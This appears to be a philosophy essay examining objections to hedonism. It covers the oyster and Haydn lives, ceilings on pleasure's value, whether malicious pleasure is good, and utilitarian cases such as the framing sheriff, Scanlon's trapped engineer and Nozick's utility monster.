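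Refusing the oyster's life is therefore poor evidence that something besides pleasure is good. Cases in which both lives are equally long are better evidence. P and Q are one such case, and Feldman's example of Porky, which Bramble discusses, is another. Porky lives in a pigsty and gets intense pleasure from sexual activity with the pigs. He has no friends and no interesting knowledge, but he is never hurt, lonely or bored. Bramble replies that bodily pleasures are easy to notice without being especially pleasant, whereas we notice only a small part of the pleasure of love or learning. This may be true of actual lives, but a critic can stipulate that Porky's total pleasure is higher.

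Nozick also raised an objection to summing happiness that does not depend on very long lives. If one person's happiness rises by 10 units a decade, from 10 in the first to 80 in the eighth, and another's falls from 80 to 10 in the same steps, both lives total 360 units. Nozick thought that most of us would prefer the improving life, even if the declining one contained slightly more happiness. A hedonist could agree that the order matters and still hold that pleasure is the only good, but would have to stop measuring a life by its total pleasure.

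### Limits on adding, and what they cost

Putting a ceiling on the value of total pleasure does not keep Haydn's life better than the oyster's. Suppose that a life with T units of pleasure has a value of 1,000 × T ÷ (T + 385), which approaches 1,000 without reaching it. Haydn's life is then worth 500. The oyster's life reaches the same value after 38,500 years and is worth more than Haydn's after that. As long as more pleasure always adds some value, a life with more total pleasure is still the better life.

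The ceiling has to apply to faint pleasures separately. If T units of faint pleasure are worth 100 × T ÷ (T + 100), the oyster never reaches 100 and Haydn stays ahead with 385. But a hedonist who thinks only the amount of pleasure matters has no reason to treat faint pleasures differently. The ceiling also makes the oyster's later pleasure nearly worthless. Once the oyster has lived for 990,000 years, another 100,000 years add only 0.09, about what Haydn gets in a week.

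The problem gets worse if the value of pleasure has a ceiling but the badness of pain does not. If the oyster also feels 0.001 units of pain a year, one-tenth of its pleasure, then after 90,000 years its pleasure has a value of 90 and its pain has also reached 90. From then on its life is bad overall, although every year has contained ten times as much pleasure as pain. A ceiling on pain would avoid this, but then further torture would hardly make life worse for someone who had already suffered a great deal of it.

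Another repair is to say that no amount of a lesser good makes up for the loss of a greater one. Mill's higher pleasures can have this kind of priority over lower ones, and Crisp's novel has it over any quantity of lemonade. Nozick asked how much higher the higher pleasures are, and whether some of them are higher than others. The question is awkward because we can place many pleasures between a Haydn quartet and warm water, each only slightly less fine than the one before. If enough of each pleasure makes up for the loss of the one before it, then enough warm water makes up for the loss of the quartet. To avoid this conclusion, we must say that somewhere in the series there are two neighbouring pleasures, almost equally fine, where no amount of the lesser makes up for the loss of the finer. Such a sharp break is hard to believe in. The only other way out is to deny that "better than" is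 transitive.

Absolute priority also has strange implications for risk. If we multiply value by probability in the usual way, a one-in-a-billion chance of reading one more great novel is worth more than a lifetime of cold drinks. People don't make choices this way, even if they say they would never trade great novels for cold drinks.

Bramble's rule that only new kinds of pleasure count means that the oyster's life soon stops gaining value, but it also means that a woman's enjoyment of her morning coffee adds nothing in itself to her life if it feels the same every day. Bramble answers that many repeated pleasures contain something subtly new, and that the rest still relax us or keep us going until the next new one. Someone enjoying a familiar scent may reasonably think that this answer leaves out the point of enjoying it. The rule seems less plausible for pain, because the hundredth identical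 migraine seems as bad as the first. A hedonist who adopts the rule needs to explain why novelty matters for pleasure and not for pain.

Pluralists can more easily explain why the oyster's life is worse, since they can say that it lacks friendship and understanding, and that more pleasure from warm water doesn't make up for them. But they still need some kind of limit within each good. Friendships also range from deep to barely friendly, and it is just as hard to believe that any number of centuries of nodding to a neighbour would be better than one close friendship.

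## Pleasure taken in another's suffering

Critics of hedonism think that a torturer's pleasure in his victim's pain is worth nothing, or even that it makes things worse. If they are right, the sufficiency claim is false, because at least one pleasure is not intrinsically good. Their view is stronger than the view that Haydn's life is better than the oyster's, since someone who prefers Haydn's life can still allow that each hour of the oyster's pleasure in warm water is worth a little.

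In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham accepted hedonism's implication that pleasure taken in another's suffering is good in itself. He described a man who enjoys the thought of his enemy's pain. This "wretched pleasure" may well be faint and short, Bentham thought, but while it lasts, and before it has any bad effects, it is "as good as any other that is not more intense". He did not conclude that the man may hurt his enemy to get it. A hedonist about value could accept or deny that such pleasures may count in deciding what to do, because that is a question about right action.

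### The cause, the act and the object

A pleasure can be connected with something bad in several ways. Something bad may have caused it, as when a woman enjoys the garden of a house she inherited because her brother died. It may be part of a bad act, as when a teenager steals a car and loves how fast it goes. Or the person may be pleased about something bad, as when a shopkeeper is delighted that his rival's shop has burned down, although he had nothing to do with the fire.

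A torturer's pleasure usually has all of these connections, so a reader who condemns it may not know which one she objects to. The simpler cases help to separate them. The woman's enjoyment of the garden seems perfectly good, and she may still wish that her brother were alive. Most people would say that the teenager should have left the car alone, but few would deny that the thrill had some value. The value of the shopkeeper's delight is much more doubtful, even though he has harmed nobody.

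Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, gives the example of someone who rightly kills a severely injured animal to put it out of its misery. Playford thinks this person ought not to enjoy the killing, even though somebody has to do it. The best case against the sufficiency claim is therefore a malicious pleasure, one taken in another's suffering or misfortune, whether or not anyone acted wrongly.

### Brentano and Broad

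The German philosopher Franz Brentano thought that a thing is good if it is worthy of love, where "love" includes taking pleasure in something. He argued from this that if pleasure is good, something else must be good too. Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

1. Every pleasure is a pleasure in something.
2. That thing may be another pleasure, but a series of pleasures in pleasures must end with something that is not a pleasure.
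3. Pleasure in something unworthy of love is itself unworthy of love.
4. So if only pleasures were worthy of love, nothing would be.

Suppose a man is pleased that he enjoyed the feeling of wind on his face during a walk. That feeling is not a pleasure, since he could have had it without liking it. If only pleasures are worthy of love, the feeling is unworthy. Then his enjoyment of it is unworthy too, and so is his pleasure in having enjoyed it. The same reasoning applies to every pleasure, so a hedonist who thinks that pleasure is good must admit that something else is good as well.

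Conee accepts the first two premises but rejects the third. The discovery of a wonder drug may be neutral apart from the good it will do, yet pleasure in the discovery seems as good as any other pleasure. A weaker premise, that pleasure in something intrinsically *bad* is not intrinsically good, is more plausible. It is enough to refute the sufficiency claim, since people sometimes enjoy others' pain and hedonists agree that pain is intrinsically bad. It does not show that anything besides pleasure is good, because the feeling of wind might be neutral. Conee says hedonists will want a defence of the premise before they accept it.

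The English philosopher C. D. Broad asked his readers to consider someone who thinks with pleasure of another person's undeserved misfortune. He thought it plain that this state of mind is worse the more intense the pleasure is. Broad granted that malice tends to increase human misery, but he thought we would condemn it as intrinsically bad even if we were quite sure it could never have any effect. Because the misfortune is undeserved, the example excludes cases like a woman's satisfaction that the man who attacked her has gone to prison.

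Broad claimed that malicious pleasure is bad, but it could be worthless without being bad, and that would be enough to refute the sufficiency claim. Two cases from Fletcher illustrate the difference. Two torturers do exactly the same thing, and each victim suffers 100 units of pain. One torturer feels nothing, and the other gets 50 units of pleasure, which his victim cannot detect.

| Value of the torturer's pleasure | He feels nothing | He enjoys it |
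|---|---|---|
| Good, as Bentham thought | −100 | −50 |
| Worthless | −100 | −100 |
| Bad, as Broad thought | −100 | −150 |

Broad gave no figures. The last row assumes that the pleasure is exactly as bad as an innocent one would be good. On Bentham's view, the torturer's enjoyment makes the episode only half as bad as it would otherwise be. Many people find that incredible, and pointing out that the episode is still very bad does not seem to make the view more believable.

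### A sadist with no victims

Fletcher's torturers have real victims, and a reader may find it hard to consider the pleasure apart from the victims' suffering. The Australian utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart removed the victims by imagining a universe in which nobody suffers, now or later. Its only conscious being falsely believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and the thought delights him.

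Smart compared this universe with an empty one, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. If the sadist's pleasure and the griever's pain each amount to 50 units, the hedonic totals are 50 for the sadist's universe, 0 for the empty one and −50 for the griever's. Smart preferred the sadist's universe to the other two, and any hedonist who ranks universes by their hedonic totals must do the same. Law (2008) remarks in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* that Smart offered the example to support utilitarianism, but that it often has the opposite effect.

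The comparison with the griever supports Smart's case better. The griever is more admirable, but his misery helps nobody, since the people he pities do not exist. It is not obvious that pointless misery makes a universe better, however much credit he deserves for feeling it. The comparison with the empty universe helps Smart less because people disagree about whether it matters that anybody exists at all.

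Neither comparison tests the sufficiency claim directly, because neither adds a pleasure while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would compare the sadist with a being who shares his false belief that others are in agony but feels nothing about it. Anyone who thinks that the sadist's universe is no better than this second being's must reject the sufficiency claim. We could also compare the sadist with a being who gets 50 units of pleasure from a false belief that others are happy. If that being's universe is better than the sadist's, false belief cannot explain why, because both beings have one. But this would refute only the proportion claim, since the sadist's pleasure might be worth less than the other being's and still be worth something.

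If the sadist's universe does seem bad, the fault might lie in his pleasure or in his hostility to the people he imagines. We can separate the two by imagining a being who wants others to be in agony and believes that they are, but who gets no pleasure from it, as some embittered people get none from their revenge. If this being's universe seems just as bad, we are objecting to the hostility, and the pleasure might still be good. Broad would have to say that the sadist's universe is worse.

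This separation is easier to make if pleasure is a felt quality, because the sadist then has a pleasant feeling, which is good, and a cruel attitude, which is bad. But if being pleased about something is itself an attitude, his pleasure at the torments is part of the cruelty, and there may be no innocent pleasure to separate from it. Either way, a hedonist about value who calls the cruel attitude intrinsically bad even when nobody suffers must give up the claim that pain is the only intrinsic evil.

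### Virtuous and vicious people

Ross prefers a universe where the virtuous are happy to one where the vicious are. This preference is about who has the pleasure, so it does not support Broad's view, which is about what the pleasure is taken in. The two can vary independently, since a cruel man can enjoy a peach and a kind woman can gloat over a rival's bad reviews.

Ross's universes also differ in who suffers. Someone might prefer the first because she cannot bear the thought of virtuous people in misery, even if she has no objection to the happiness of the vicious. We can rule out this explanation by removing all pain from both universes, so that the virtuous have all the pleasure in the first and the vicious have all of it in the second. Anyone who still prefers the first must reject the proportion claim.

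She can still keep the sufficiency claim. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, illustrates Ross's view by supposing that a good man's pleasure is worth 30 and a bad man's equally intense pleasure is worth 10, which is still good. The cruel man's pleasure in his peach also seems to be worth something. The world would seem worse if the peach had tasted of nothing, unless he deserves to go without, as a hedonist who follows Feldman in adjusting pleasures for desert might say. Ross's example is therefore weaker evidence than Broad's against the sufficiency claim, though it is good evidence that equal pleasures can differ in value.

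### Outweighed by other evils

Hedonists can agree that a case of malice is bad overall by giving pain more weight than pleasure. In Conee's example, Robinson takes pleasure in what he knows to be Smith's pain. Both last two seconds, with the pleasure at 2 units and the pain at 1 unit. The pleasure comes to 2 × 2 = 4 and the pain to 1 × 2 = 2, so the total is +2. A hedonist who counts pain double gets 4 − 4 = 0, and one who counts it more than double gets a negative total, although Robinson's pleasure is still good.

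This explains why Robinson and Smith's situation could be bad, but not why Robinson's pleasure would not improve it. The victim's pain is the same in both of Fletcher's torture cases, so it cannot explain why the one with more pleasure seems worse. And Smart's universe contains no pain to outweigh the sadist's pleasure.

Conee therefore suggests that we have trouble thinking about malice without the evils that usually go with it. Most beliefs are true, so a person's belief that someone is suffering is some evidence that someone is. Malicious people are also often unhappy. A painful quarrel may have made them malicious, they may have qualms about their malice, and they tend to be upset when the people they dislike do well. Conee thinks that these evils tend to be worse when the malicious pleasure is greater, which could explain why Broad thought that the pleasure itself gets worse as it becomes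 more intense. Thinking about malice is also unpleasant, and we may mistake our displeasure for a perception that the pleasure is bad. Conee claims to have shown only that Broad's objection is not decisive.

Fletcher adds other sources of distortion. We know that torture is wrong, which may affect our separate judgment of the pleasure. We also judge the torturer's character. Fletcher cites Smart's observation that when a character trait nearly always does harm, people easily come to think it bad in itself. They may then think the same of the pleasure that goes with it. Finally, most malicious pleasures are taken in pain that serves no purpose.

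To remove these influences, Fletcher describes two dentists who each pull a tooth to prevent future toothache. Both cause the same unavoidable pain. One works as gently as he can but secretly enjoys the patient's pain, while the other feels nothing. Fletcher thinks it is not so obviously wrong to call the sadistic dentist's pleasure good, and concludes that at least some malicious pleasures have value.

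Law uses a very similar case but reports a different reaction. A sadistic superhero catches criminals and never hurts them more than necessary, but enjoys hurting them. Another superhero does the same without enjoying it. Law says it seems counter-intuitive that the world with the sadistic superhero is better. In both Law's and Fletcher's examples the act is right and the pain is necessary, so the distortions Fletcher describes cannot explain why the superhero's pleasure seems worse than the dentist's. Perhaps readers half imagine that the dentist enjoys using his skill or doing the patient good, although the example requires him to enjoy the patient's wince.

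Explanations by association also apply to judgments that hedonists want to keep. Innocent pleasures usually go with health, friendship and rest, so someone could argue that we call them good in themselves only because of that association. A hedonist who dismisses the judgment about malicious pleasure therefore needs a reason to trust the judgment about the pleasure of a warm bath. The reason may be that people feel directly how pleasant the bath is, whereas they usually judge malice from outside. But a person who has gloated over someone's failure has felt that pleasure too, and can ask later whether it was worth having. Some people are only ashamed of having gloated, while others think they would rather not have had the pleasure.

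### Good for the sadist

Law holds that a malicious pleasure may be good for the person who has it even if it makes the world no better. To test whether an enjoyment benefits someone, he compares two people whose lives are the same except that one has it. If Smith enjoys throwing a ball of paper into a bin from across the room and Jones does not, Smith's life goes slightly better. A life made up of such pleasures would not be good, but it does not follow that each adds nothing.

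Law applies the test to three people near a public torture. A good person sees it and is sickened, a sadist sees it and enjoys it, and a second sadist, who would have enjoyed it, walks past without noticing. Law accepts that the good person is best off in the long run, because a decent character gives access to sources of well-being that sadists lack. But he thinks the second sadist is worst off, because he has the same bad character as the first and missed the enjoyment.

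One objection is that watching the torture makes a sadist more sadistic and so less likely ever to be happy. Law answers by supposing that both men have been cruel for so long that one more torture makes no difference. Another is that the sadist will hate himself afterwards. Law doubts that every sadist would. Even if every sadist did, it would mean only that the sadist got some pleasure, which was good for him, and then some guilt, which was bad for him.

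The philosopher Geoffrey Scarre argues that nobody can do well without self-respect, and that self-respect requires respect for others. Law replies that a racist may respect himself for his honesty in business and his kindness to his family. He might have a deeper self-respect if he recognised that people of other races matter as much as he does, but he still benefits from the self-respect he has.

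Psychologists have found that people do not talk about happiness quite as Law's view suggests. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues gave participants descriptions of people who felt good and were satisfied with their lives, but who lived either morally or immorally. Participants were less willing to call someone happy if that person lived immorally, even when the descriptions of feelings matched.

This finding is about how people use the word "happy". They may use it partly to praise a life, and so withhold it from a contented criminal while agreeing that he feels wonderful. A hedonist can then stop using the word and say that pleasure is what benefits the criminal. Even if participants had said that the criminal was badly off, they could still be mistaken about well-being. A wicked person's happiness may also have nothing to do with anyone's suffering, so judgments about it are closer to Ross's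 example than to Broad's. An experiment on malicious pleasure would describe two tortures that differ only in whether the torturer enjoys them, and ask which is worse.

Playford rejects Law's conclusion and holds that pleasure is good only when we take it in something good. When a person enjoys reading a good book or giving to charity, their capacity for pleasure is working as it should, and the pleasure adds value beyond that of the reading or the gift. A sadist's capacity for pleasure is malfunctioning, because he takes pleasure in the wrong sort of thing. His pleasure is therefore bad, in addition to anything bad he has done, and it is not good for him.

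Treating sadistic pleasure as a malfunction explains why it seems worse to enjoy killing an injured animal than to do it sadly. But a malfunction does not always harm the person it affects. If a vending machine drops two chocolate bars for the price of one, the customer is better off. Playford still has to show that the sadist, unlike the customer, does not benefit. Small neutral pleasures are also difficult for Playford's account. Throwing paper into a bin is not worthwhile in itself, so either Smith's enjoyment of it is worth nothing, which is hard to accept, or pleasure can be good without being about anything good.

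Playford also draws support from experiments on rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Some rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves up to 7,000 times an hour. They ignored food when hungry and crossed floors that gave them electric shocks, and some would have starved if the experimenters had not disconnected them. Playford thinks it obvious that living like this for long would be bad for a human being, and infers that pleasure as such is not intrinsically good. This does not follow, because a life of pressing levers could be bad for leaving out everything else, even if each press does some good. The rats may also have pressed the lever more from compulsion than from enjoyment.

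Law therefore has the stronger argument about well-being, but it does little to help hedonists about value. If the sadist benefits from his pleasure but the world is no better for it, as when a fraudster benefits from money he should not have, then how good the world is depends on more than pleasure and pain. Law himself treats this benefit as a problem for utilitarians, who must count it in favour of what the sadist does.

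### Does the value of a pleasure depend on its object?

Bentham's position rests on the thought that the sadist's pleasure is still a pleasure, and Broad's on the thought that it is a pleasure in suffering. Some philosophers accept both, and say that it is good that the sadist is pleased but bad that he is pleased by suffering. This sounds odd, because there is only one event, and it is not clear how both descriptions should count in judging how good it is.

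Zimmerman proposes to avoid the oddity by denying that "Smith is pleased" describes anything with a value of its own. He begins with a point that a Benthamite hedonist should accept. If we know only that Jones's pleasure has an intensity of 20 and Smith's an intensity of 10, we cannot say which is better, because we do not know how long each lasts. Zimmerman calls such descriptions evaluatively incomplete.

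He suggests that "Smith is pleased" may also be incomplete because it leaves out what Smith is pleased about. "Smith is pleased at Jones's pain" might be complete, and bad. If so, Smith's being pleased has no intrinsic value for the badness to cancel. Its value on a particular occasion comes from the fuller state of affairs, so it is bad when he is pleased at Jones's pain and may be good when he is pleased with his dinner.

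Zimmerman does not claim to prove this and admits that it is very hard to say which descriptions are complete. Someone might also want to know how intense Smith's pleasure is, whether Jones deserves his pain, whether Smith is a good man, or whether Jones is in pain at all. If each of these can change the value, we may have to describe the whole world before we can call anything in it good. A critic of hedonism can accept that risk, but doing so makes "pleasure is good" much vaguer than it seemed.

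Goldstein (1989), in *Pleasure and pain*, defends the opposite view, that all pleasure is good in itself and all pain is bad in itself. He argues that pleasure is good because it is pleasurable, which is true of every pleasure. On this view, it makes no sense to wait until we know what Smith is pleased about before calling his pleasure good in itself, because we already know what makes it good. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, likewise argues that pleasures have value even when they are undeserved or taken in bad objects.

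Goldstein's argument depends on the assumption that what makes a thing good in one setting makes it good in every setting. But a joke's humor can improve a speech and make a eulogy worse. A critic could say that pleasantness likewise makes a walk better and an act of torture worse. Goldstein could answer that a joke is good in a speech because of its effect on the listeners, whereas pleasure is good in itself. The critic can reply that pleasure is intrinsically good only in Hurka's looser sense, which allows its value to vary with its surroundings.

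Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, suggests that pleasure may be a physical or functional state that motivates us to seek pleasure itself. In that case, its value may come from our wanting it, and so would not be strictly intrinsic. This would undermine Goldstein's claim that pleasure is good in itself, but it would not support Broad. The sadist wants his pleasure as much as anyone else wants theirs, so if wanting gives pleasure its value, his is as valuable as any other.

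The strongest support for Goldstein comes from pain. If pleasure in suffering is bad because it is the wrong response, then distress at suffering ought to be good because it is the right one, and Zimmerman says this is arguable. But suppose a nurse lies awake in distress over a patient she has already done everything to help. Her distress reflects well on her, but it is hard to believe the world is better for it, and a friend who could give her a night's sleep would gladly do so. Someone who agrees about the nurse can still side with Broad about the torturer, but must then explain why a bad object can remove the goodness of a pleasure but not the badness of a pain.

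## When maximising pleasure would justify harming an innocent person

If Bentham was right that malicious pleasure is good in itself, a torturer's enjoyment makes his crime slightly less bad. The enjoyment of onlookers makes it less bad still, and with enough onlookers the total pleasure exceeds the pain. A hedonist who also thinks the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure minus pain then has to say that the torture is right.

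Suppose that an afternoon of torture costs an innocent man 10,000 units, counting both his pain and the pleasure he will miss later because of it. Each spectator gains 1 unit, and the torture makes no difference to anyone else. With n spectators:

hedonic total = (n × 1) − 10,000

With 10,000 spectators the total is 0, so the torture is no worse than letting the man go home, but with 10,001 the total is +1. Unless the organisers could please the crowd some other way, such as by putting on a play, the maximising hedonist has to say that they ought to torture him.

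Apart from the facts of the case, this verdict depends on three premises:

1. Pleasure is good and pain is bad, each in proportion to its amount, and nothing else is good or bad in itself.
2. Gains and losses to different people add up.
3. The right act is the one that produces the greatest total.

Hedonism about value supplies only the first.

A hedonistic egoist needs neither the second premise nor a crowd, because she counts only her own pleasure. The victim's loss matters only through its effect on her, for example if hearing his screams upsets her. Suppose ordering the torture would give her 1 unit of pleasure, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that she will go to prison and lose 2,000 units. Her expected loss is 2 units, so she should leave him alone. If she can bribe a judge and reduce the chance to 1 in 4,000, her expected loss is only half a unit and she should go ahead. Neither calculation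 includes the victim's loss of 10,000 units, so the answer would be the same if he lost ten million.

### Giving up one premise at a time

A hedonist who gives up the third premise can say that the torture produces one more unit of good and is still wrong. But some ways of weakening the premise don't go far enough. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, defends a utilitarianism based on people's preferences instead of their pleasures, and gives some value to free choice itself. Under his proposal, an act that isn't the best is still permissible if the shortfall is no greater than the value of being free to choose. If that freedom is worth 5 units, the organisers may cancel the torture, since cancelling produces only 1 unit less good. But they may also go ahead, and if there are 20,000 spectators, they must go ahead. A theory that rules out the torture has to forbid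 some acts even when they have the best results.

Without the second premise, there are 10,001 separate gains of 1 unit, and none of them looks like a good reason to impose a loss of 10,000 units. But the premise is hard to give up completely, because it explains why a dispatcher with one ambulance should send it to the crash with five victims rather than the crash with one.

The first premise is the easiest to replace, because a theory that maximises something other than pleasure can also justify harming an innocent person. Moore thought that the right act is the one that produces the most good, and he counted the appreciation of beauty as a good. Suppose that a choir has a boy castrated to preserve his voice. The boy loses 10,000 units of good, and each listener gains 10 units from hearing something more beautiful than she would otherwise have heard. With 1,001 listeners, the net gain is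 10,010 − 10,000 = 10 units. A theory that maximises knowledge would likewise justify a fatal experiment on an unwilling subject if scientists learned enough from it.

Moore, unlike a hedonist, can count cruelty as an evil in addition to the pain it causes. If the cruelty of castrating the boy adds 5,000 units of evil, the choir needs 1,501 listeners instead of 1,001 to justify it. This makes the harm harder to justify but does not forbid it. If cruelty were infinitely bad, no amount of beauty could outweigh it. But under a theory that minimises cruelty, the choir should still castrate one boy if that were the only way to stop a rival choir from castrating two.

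The torture case is therefore an objection to the three premises together and does not by itself refute hedonism about value. Someone who thinks that knowledge, beauty and friendship are good for their own sake must also answer it if she believes we should add up value and maximise the total.

### The sheriff, the engineer and the monster

People might object to several things in the torture case, including the malice, the small gain to each spectator, and the deliberate harm. Three well-known examples help to separate these objections.

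H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who can prevent serious riots only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the version in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the riots would kill hundreds of people. The people saved are not enjoying anyone's pain, and each of them stands to lose as much as the man does. Most people also think numbers matter when lives are at stake. The objection is therefore to maximising itself. Someone can agree that hundreds of deaths are much worse than one and still think the sheriff must not kill an innocent man to prevent them.

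*What We Owe to Many* (Suikkanen 2004) retells T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, a television engineer who is looking after the broadcast of a World Cup final when a transmitter falls on him and gives him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by cutting the wires, which would interrupt the match for half an hour for billions of viewers. Suppose the shocks make Jones 10,000 units worse off, and an interruption would make each of a billion viewers a thousandth of a unit worse off. The viewers' losses would total 1,000,000 units, so the maximising hedonist leaves Jones where he is. An accident trapped Jones, and the viewers wish him no harm. The verdict against him comes only from adding up many small disappointments, none of them nearly as bad as what he is going through.

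In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a "utility monster" that gains much more from any sacrifice by others than they lose. If the monster gains 10,001 units from eating a man and he loses 10,000, a maximising hedonist must feed him to it, and then the next man too. The case tests another part of the second premise, the claim that one individual's gain cancels another's loss unit for unit, however happy or unhappy each already is. The objection doesn't depend on adding up a crowd's tiny gains, because the monster is the only beneficiary.

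A hedonist could respond by giving extra weight to losses that leave someone badly off. If the man's loss counts triple, the monster has to gain more than 30,000 units from eating him, which it will if its appetite is large enough. The extra weight also fails in the torture case, where tripling the victim's loss only raises the number of spectators required to 30,001. The hedonist may do better to question whether we can imagine the monster's pleasure at all. That pleasure has to exceed everything a person can lose, so imagining an ordinary glutton's pleasure is not enough.

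### Counting every effect

Utilitarians often reply that such acts do not produce the greatest total. People may find out what the sheriff did and stop trusting the law, which Smart thought could have worse results than hundreds of painful deaths. The sheriff is also certain that the innocent man will die, but thinks a riot only probable. Smart said that tyrants who kill millions for the sake of a future paradise similarly treat guesses about the future as certainties, and forget that carrying out atrocities brutalises those who do it.

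This is good advice for actual sheriffs and tyrants. But McCloskey could change the story so that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out, and Smart admitted that a utilitarian must then tell the sheriff to frame the man. Smart could not fairly object to the change, because he made a similar stipulation himself. In his example, he promises a dying man on a desert island to give the man's gold to a jockey club, but gives it to a hospital instead. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it cannot weaken people's confidence in promises.

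The reply also makes the man's life depend on how well the sheriff can keep a secret, which is the wrong basis for deciding whether to spare him. Suppose that framing him would save 300 people but lead to his death, and that exposure would eventually cause 3,000 deaths by destroying trust in the courts. If the chance of exposure is 9%, the expected number of deaths from exposure is 270, which is less than the 299 lives that framing him saves on balance, so the sheriff should frame him. If the chance is 11%, the expected number is 330, so the sheriff should spare him.

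Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, answers that these examples lose much of their force because they are fanciful. Moral feelings developed among people whose secrets usually came out, so they may be a poor guide to a world of perfect secrecy. Sprigge adds that utilitarianism could not criticise ordinary morality if the two never conflicted. Both points help with the sheriff, but they help less with the engineer, whose accident is unlikely but not fanciful, and whose rescue would do no hidden damage to law or trust.

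### Following rules instead of calculating

Another reply is that people should not decide each case by its own results. Harsanyi distinguishes act utilitarians, who ask whether this act would raise the total, from rule utilitarians, who ask which rule would have the best results if everybody knew about it.

Harsanyi's voting example shows that rule utilitarianism has some merit of its own. A measure has 1,000 supporters and 800 opponents, and voting is a slight nuisance. An act utilitarian who supports the measure will vote only if she expects her vote to decide the result, which is very unlikely, so most supporters stay home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians can choose only between a rule that all of them vote and a rule that none do, so they all vote and win.

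In the sheriff's case, the question becomes whether a society should let its officials frame innocent people whenever this seems useful. John Rawls called such an institution "telishment". According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on his article, Rawls distinguished a practice from the particular actions within it, and used the distinction to defend utilitarianism against the charge that it would justify punishing the innocent. Utility can justify a practice of punishment whose rules require officials to punish only the guilty. Telishment would be much harder to justify, because people couldn't tell whether a convict was guilty or be sure they wouldn't be framed next.

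McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argues that rule utilitarianism is no more satisfactory than act utilitarianism. As Smart reports the argument, an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. The same could be true of a system of public torture in which, once a year, officials choose one person at random out of a billion and torture him on television. If the victim loses 10,000 units of pleasure and everyone else gains 1 unit from watching, each person's expected loss from the risk of being chosen is 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00001 units. Rule utilitarianism would then favour the system unless the average person also loses nearly a whole unit through fear of being chosen, and people seldom worry much about a one-in-a-billion risk.

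Defenders of the rule version also have to explain why anyone should obey a useful rule when breaking it would be more useful. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, explains how this problem makes the rule version "collapse" into the act version. If a rule's only point is to promote some value, and breaking it on this occasion would promote more of that value, there is no good objection to breaking it. A sheriff who is sure of secrecy can agree that telishment would be a terrible institution and still ask why this should stop him today.

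Scanlon thinks his theory avoids the problem because we judge principles partly by the security they give us, meaning the justified confidence that others will not treat us in certain ways. Generally accepted principles can provide this confidence, but particular acts cannot. Harsanyi also cares about security, and says that people would be less willing to rely on promises if everyone knew they were easy to break. But for him a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh security, as in the televised torture case.

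Smart considered character rather than rules. He thought we would dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to frame an innocent person, since a man that tough would be dangerous if he were ever tempted to do wrong. A utilitarian might therefore prefer to be too squeamish to do what utilitarianism requires in extreme cases. This makes utilitarians sound easier to live with, but the theory still implies that a sheriff who is too squeamish to frame an innocent person in such a case acts wrongly, even though we should be glad he has that character.

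### Leaving out malicious pleasure

Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total. He thinks our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of sadism. People with such preferences still belong to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality has no claim to be considered.

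With this exclusion, the crowd's pleasure is not counted, and the total is −10,000 however large the crowd is. A hedonist about value has more trouble justifying the exclusion than Harsanyi does. Harsanyi can disregard a preference without denying that any experience is good or bad, whereas a hedonist who disregards the crowd's pleasure leaves out something she thinks is good. Excluding envy is a worse problem for her, because she would have to disregard the pain of feeling it. Harsanyi also admits that there is no clear formal criterion for which interests are legitimate, and says that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

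The exclusion does not help when the pleasure is innocent. Suppose the spectators think they are watching a play, admire the victim as a gifted actor, and each gain 1 unit of pleasure. They are not being cruel, and their pleasure is as good as any other theatregoer's. With 10,001 of them, the maximising hedonist still has to approve of the torture, and this seems hardly less terrible than when the crowd was sadistic. The malice adds to the horror of the original case, but the objection remains without it. What changes is the basis of the objection, since nobody can now say that the pleasure is worthless.

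Harsanyi has a further defence because he counts the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Most theatregoers who learned the truth would want the torture to stop, and most football fans would want someone to free Jones. But some fans would not care about Jones. Their indifference is not sadism, envy, resentment or malice, so nothing on Harsanyi's list excludes their wish to see the match, and the wishes of a billion such fans would outweigh Jones's.

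### Rights and limits on adding

A hedonist can combine her theory of value with rights. Hurka describes views on which the value of life gives us a duty to preserve it and a stronger duty not to destroy it. On these views, it can be wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five. The hedonist can likewise hold that the duty not to inflict pain is stronger than the duty to prevent it. The sheriff must then leave the man alone, even though the hedonist agrees that more people will suffer as a result.

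The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised a puzzle about rights, which Hogan discusses. Suppose that a sheriff could frame one man to stop a corrupt colleague from framing five. A right not to be framed forbids this, although it means that more people are framed. If framing people is so bad, it is odd that the sheriff may not act to reduce it. The usual answer is that a right limits what each person may do to others and does not set a target for how much of something there should be. A hedonist can accept that answer, but she must then explain why inflicting pain is worse than failing to prevent the same pain. Pain feels the same whoever causes it, so her explanation will probably have to appeal to something like respect for persons. That appeal is consistent with hedonism about value, but it gives up the simplicity of judging everything by pleasure and pain.

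Rights against being harmed do not help Jones, because nobody attacked him. He needs a limit on adding together other people's pleasures. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he counts only individual people's objections against a principle. As Suikkanen explains, nobody experiences the combined joy of billions of viewers, so nobody can cite it as a reason to leave Jones there. Each viewer can cite only her own disappointment, which is trivial compared with half an hour of electric shocks.

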